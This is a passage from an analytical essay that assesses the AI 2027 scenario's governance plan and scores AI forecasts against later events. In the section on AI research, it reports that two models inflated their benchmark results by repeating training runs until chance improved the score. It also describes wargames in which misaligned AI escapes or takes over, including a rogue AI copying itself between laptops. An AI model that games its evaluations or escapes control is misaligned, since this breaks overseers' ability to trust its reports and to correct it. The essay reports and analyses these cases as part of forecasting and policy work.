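Naam similarly argues that the plan's proposals violate the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy, though he grants that its aims are anti-authoritarian. Mowshowitz replies that free countries accepted far harsher restrictions during Covid and the world wars without becoming dictatorships. But those emergencies ended within a few years, whereas the controls in Plan A would last more than a decade.

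The authors also disagree with one another about how much the plan depends on publishing all AI research. One of them wrote in the comments that it is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A". Kokotajlo considers it the second most important part, after avoiding an intelligence explosion, and probably the least likely to happen. In one of the group's wargames, the players limited computing power but couldn't see how anyone used it. After a few years of little progress on safety, a new administration let the companies race, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this sort of thing happening about twice. Even if his co-author is right that milder transparency would be enough, those games suggest that a deal can fail just because the next president doesn't want it.

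One of the authors thinks almost all the disagreement with Krier comes down to whether superintelligence is possible. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees the wider dispute in much the same way. He suggests that the two sides should agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect the triggers to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that people have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

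### Do crises make impossible agreements possible?

The authors' main answer to "never going to happen" is that political limits can shift very quickly. Kokotajlo's example is the Second World War, when the US and the Soviet Union went from being near-enemies to planning a war together after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Mowshowitz adds peace treaties that looked impossible until both sides signed, and the lockdowns and huge cash payments of 2020.

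These examples support different parts of the plan. The wartime alliance shows that rivals can start working together within months, but they had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them. They didn't open their weapons laboratories to each other, and Soviet spies stole the atomic secrets. They became rivals again soon after winning. The Covid measures were mostly domestic, so no government had to trust or inspect another. They are better evidence that the US could regulate its own companies in an emergency, as Kokotajlo now recommends, than that it could make a deal with China.

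The aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis is a closer parallel. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, and the first limits on their missiles took almost ten years. The 1991 START treaty followed nine years of work, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal by MIRI, an institute that wants to halt advanced AI research. Friedman calculates that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years.

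Inspection has also become less common. Nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and verified compliance has been declining for thirty years, according to Uppsala University (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. A crisis could reverse this trend, but only if it led governments to make the kind of agreement they have been abandoning.

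In Kokotajlo's own games, about 100 in all, players representing the US and China often made the supposedly impossible deal to shut AI down, though not in most games. They usually agreed only after a superintelligent AI had escaped, when it was too late to solve the problem. Three or four games ended with an international agreement in force, a secret government project still running, and a rogue AI moving between laptops.

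### What governments and voters have done

In 2026, the American government moved faster than it does in most of those games. The Trump administration had opposed almost all AI regulation. Then Claude Mythos appeared, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. By Kokotajlo's account, the administration used export controls to stop the deployment of Claude because it feared that users could get round the safeguards. He finds this encouraging because it shows that a government can recognise a danger and change course quickly.

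The episode counts against the assumption that governments act only after a disaster. It also weakens Friedman's argument, because the president didn't have to wait for Congress or the courts. But stopping one company's product is much easier than running an inspection system for ten years with a foreign rival. The authors also complain that the public can't see how such decisions are made or whether the blocked model was more dangerous than its competitors, and Krier worries about exactly this kind of unchecked power.

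Relations between Washington and the AI companies have also differed from those in *AI 2027*, in which the leading company captures the administration. In reality, the administration has repeatedly fought with Anthropic. Kokotajlo now thinks governance is going better than he expected and alignment is going worse.

The assumption that AI becomes a leading political issue looks stronger. Members of Congress discuss loss of control, and a significant share of Americans consider an AI takeover a serious threat. But the politics hasn't developed as AI specialists expected. Kokotajlo says that almost everyone he knew expected jobs to drive public concern, and few foresaw anger about the water that data centres use. Voters who reject a local data centre may slow AI down even if they have no view on China or superintelligence.

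This makes it hard to treat the US as a single actor that chooses a strategy, as the scenario does once its president has decided. Town voters, members of Congress, the White House and the companies already pursue different aims. Plan A needs them to support the same policy through at least two more presidential elections after the deal begins.

Diplomacy has so far stayed close to the narrow talks that Carnegie recommends. When Trump met Xi in May 2026, AI was on the agenda along with trade, Taiwan and Iran, according to *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion article in Townhall. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named weaponisation and runaway AI as the risks that needed the leaders' attention. The article's author had recently reminded a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination,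 and the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

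## How scenarios and their critics have scored against events

Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* can now be checked, as can many forecasts by people who expected slower progress. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. Those who expected AI to change the economy slowly have not been wrong so far, but this is weak evidence about who will be right later, because hardly anyone expected large effects on growth or employment by the end of 2026.

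### Forecasts of AI's abilities

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

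Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April. Todd predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

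He blames two mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will predict far too low a score.

Almost everyone expected AI to take longer to solve a major open problem in mathematics than it did. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few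 who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasts for 2025 alone look much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's forecasts with the results, and the median answers were close on most tests.

| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
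| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 than the median respondent here expected a year earlier, so the verdict depends a lot on whose forecasts one counts. AI researchers have also forecast well before. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that, taken together, they got the pace "just right" over the next six years.

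By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament on existential risk had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Superforecasters were as accurate as the experts overall, but less accurate on AI. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, as biologists did on the virology test.

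### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 numerical predictions from their own scenario with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. In the scenario, AI reaches fully automated coding 21 months after publication and superintelligence after 32 months, both in 2027. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would come after 32 and 49 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

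AI 2027 was much more accurate on some measures than others. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, slightly less than the actual figure of about $20 billion. But OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5%, instead of the predicted 85%. The leading American company was also at most two months ahead of its American rivals, instead of three to nine.

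The 65% partly reflects how the AI Futures Project averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the project averaged by subject to keep computing power from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. On the length of coding tasks, progress was either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as predicted, because the graph the project originally published contained an error. The project also marked the scenario down for overestimating how much AI would speed up research, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, it accepted that this was arguably too harsh.

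The estimated pace has risen since. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75% in a note added in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. All six now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

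This is one estimate about one company, and METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In the scenario, algorithmic research is 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Algorithms account for about half of progress, so overall progress is roughly 1.45 times as fast, which is below METR's central estimate but within its range.

The scenario's critics are also hard to score because its forecast dates have moved in both directions. When the dates moved later in July 2025, the physicist titotal's critique of the timeline model looked vindicated. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead were moving them earlier again (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). But titotal's main complaint was that there was little evidence for the model's curve, and that can be true even if the forecast date proves accurate.

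Someone with no connection to the project runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which gives each prediction one of six grades, from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable", and lists evidence on both sides. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and a person approves each change of grade. The tracker isn't fully independent, because it calibrates partly against the scenario authors' own grading. Published revenues and benchmark scores are a better independent check, since anyone can compare them with the scenario's text.

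### Does AI speed up AI research?

*AI 2027* depends more on this premise than on any other, and two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models choose experiments. Its eight research tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2.

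Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multipliers have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are therefore getting much quicker at matching a good human result, but their lead over it is growing far more slowly.

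*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for Sol's slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Two newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still fell short of it.

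These results are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with an invented component. The human experts hadn't invented anything either, since about 92% of their submissions used or combined existing methods and the rest modified one. So a lot of useful research may not need invention, or 40 hours may be too short for it. Epoch AI's test uses a single human method that researchers already knew had worked. Most human researchers who tried to invent something equally good would probably fail too.

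TasteVal also gives models a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. TasteVal does not test how well models choose what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing and about 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

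AI can therefore already speed up well-defined research, which is all the scenario needs for 2026. Its fiftyfold speed-up by September 2027 probably also requires AI that can choose problems and invent methods. Neither study found AI that could do this.

### Revenue, adoption and profit

AI companies' revenue has beaten most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* projected revenue of $38 billion a year for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

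The effects on other businesses look much smaller. A quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

Revenue can grow quickly without moving the other figures much. Even $100 billion is about a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. A few software companies can spend heavily on AI while millions of small firms spend nothing, and surveys that count firms give a small firm as much weight as a large one. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, so profits don't rise. McKinsey's 37% would also stay the same if AI's effect doubled at the companies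 that already reported an effect.

Another possible reason is that high test scores don't make a model a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

AI adoption has been slow, but that doesn't clearly support the sceptics. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of 5.7%.

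### Why these results don't settle 2030 or 2050

GDP and employment have shown no large effects from AI. Economists such as Dietrich Vollrath and Benjamin Jones, who doubt that growth will become explosive, would have predicted this. But *AI 2027* would have predicted it too, because its robot economy doesn't start until 2028.

An ordinary year proves little about whether explosive growth is coming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives explosive growth by 2050 a 20% chance. They think GDP had a 95% chance of looking normal in 2026 if such growth is coming, and a 99% chance if it isn't. If GDP does look normal, their 20% should fall to 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.792), or about 19%.

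Wrong predictions about AI capabilities are more informative, but mostly about timing. If AI progresses at 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence arrives about a year and a half late. That delay matters a great deal for a plan that starts in 2027, but hardly at all for a claim about 2050. It also doesn't show whether factories could convert in a year once superintelligence arrives.

Many people found GPT-5 disappointing and took that as support for the view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these people may not have understood their thesis, which is largely about how slowly technologies spread. For the same reason, a score of 94% on FrontierMath doesn't refute it.

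### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a much older scenario that people are still scoring. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", industry grows until resources become so expensive to extract that too little money is left for new factories and machines. Industrial output then collapses in the twenty-first century, and food production and population fall after it. When the model starts with twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead.

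Outside specialists soon reviewed World3. In 1973, a group at the University of Sussex published a critique with separate chapters on subjects such as resources, population, farming, pollution and energy. They found that improving technology by a percent or two a year in the right places could postpone the model's collapse indefinitely. The American edition, *Models of Doom*, included a reply from the MIT team. The same year, the economist William Nordhaus criticized an earlier model by Jay Forrester, on which World3 was based, in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He complained that Forrester hadn't estimated the model's equations from data and had left out technological progress, new discoveries of resources and the switch to substitutes when prices rise.

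The critics were right about discoveries. Known oil reserves are now more than three times the figure in the book, despite half a century of consumption. Yet in 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the model with data for 1970–2000 and found that the standard run fitted well, and better than two more optimistic runs. Growth continues past 2000 in the standard run, so his comparison tested the growth but not the later collapse.

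In 2021, the analyst Gaya Herrington found that newer data most closely fit two other runs, one with twice the resources and one with rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both within about a decade or two of her study, but the first ends in collapse and the second in a much milder decline, so the two sides' main disagreement was still unresolved after fifty years of data.

Some people have also scored the book on a prediction it didn't make, that oil would run out by 1992. The claim comes from a table of how long known reserves would last. At the 1970 rate of consumption, there was enough oil for 31 years. If consumption grew by 3.9% a year, the time would be

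ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) ÷ 0.039 = 20 years.

The next column assumed five times as much oil, which would last 50 years. The MIT team expected people to find more oil, and wanted to show that growing consumption uses up even a large extra supply quickly.

### Problems with scoring

Some predictions are too vague to grade. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that its authors didn't name the company they described as leading by up to two months. The authors had also predicted that AI systems would no longer do anything as shocking as they had in 2023–2024 unless users encouraged them. In 2025, a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked, and the authors couldn't decide whether that counted. Other predictions were too easy, such as the scenario's account of how companies train models, which the authors admit was already true when the scenario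 appeared.

Graders can also choose what to count. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* called this his clearest miss because the best figure at the time was $60 billion. The writer softened the wording after a reader objected that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, especially before April. The prediction was almost exactly right if OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are added together.

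The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them the next, which makes selective grading harder. It has graded 69 so far, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The report's team grades its own predictions, but outsiders can check every verdict.

Few of the predictions scored so far are about politics or logistics. The State of AI Report predicted a backlash against data centres, which did become a campaign issue. It gave itself only a partial hit because it had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* marks Aschenbrenner wrong for predicting that freely available models would fall far behind. His prediction that the US government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is still open. *AI 2027*'s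 figure of a million robots a month can't be scored until the end of 2028.
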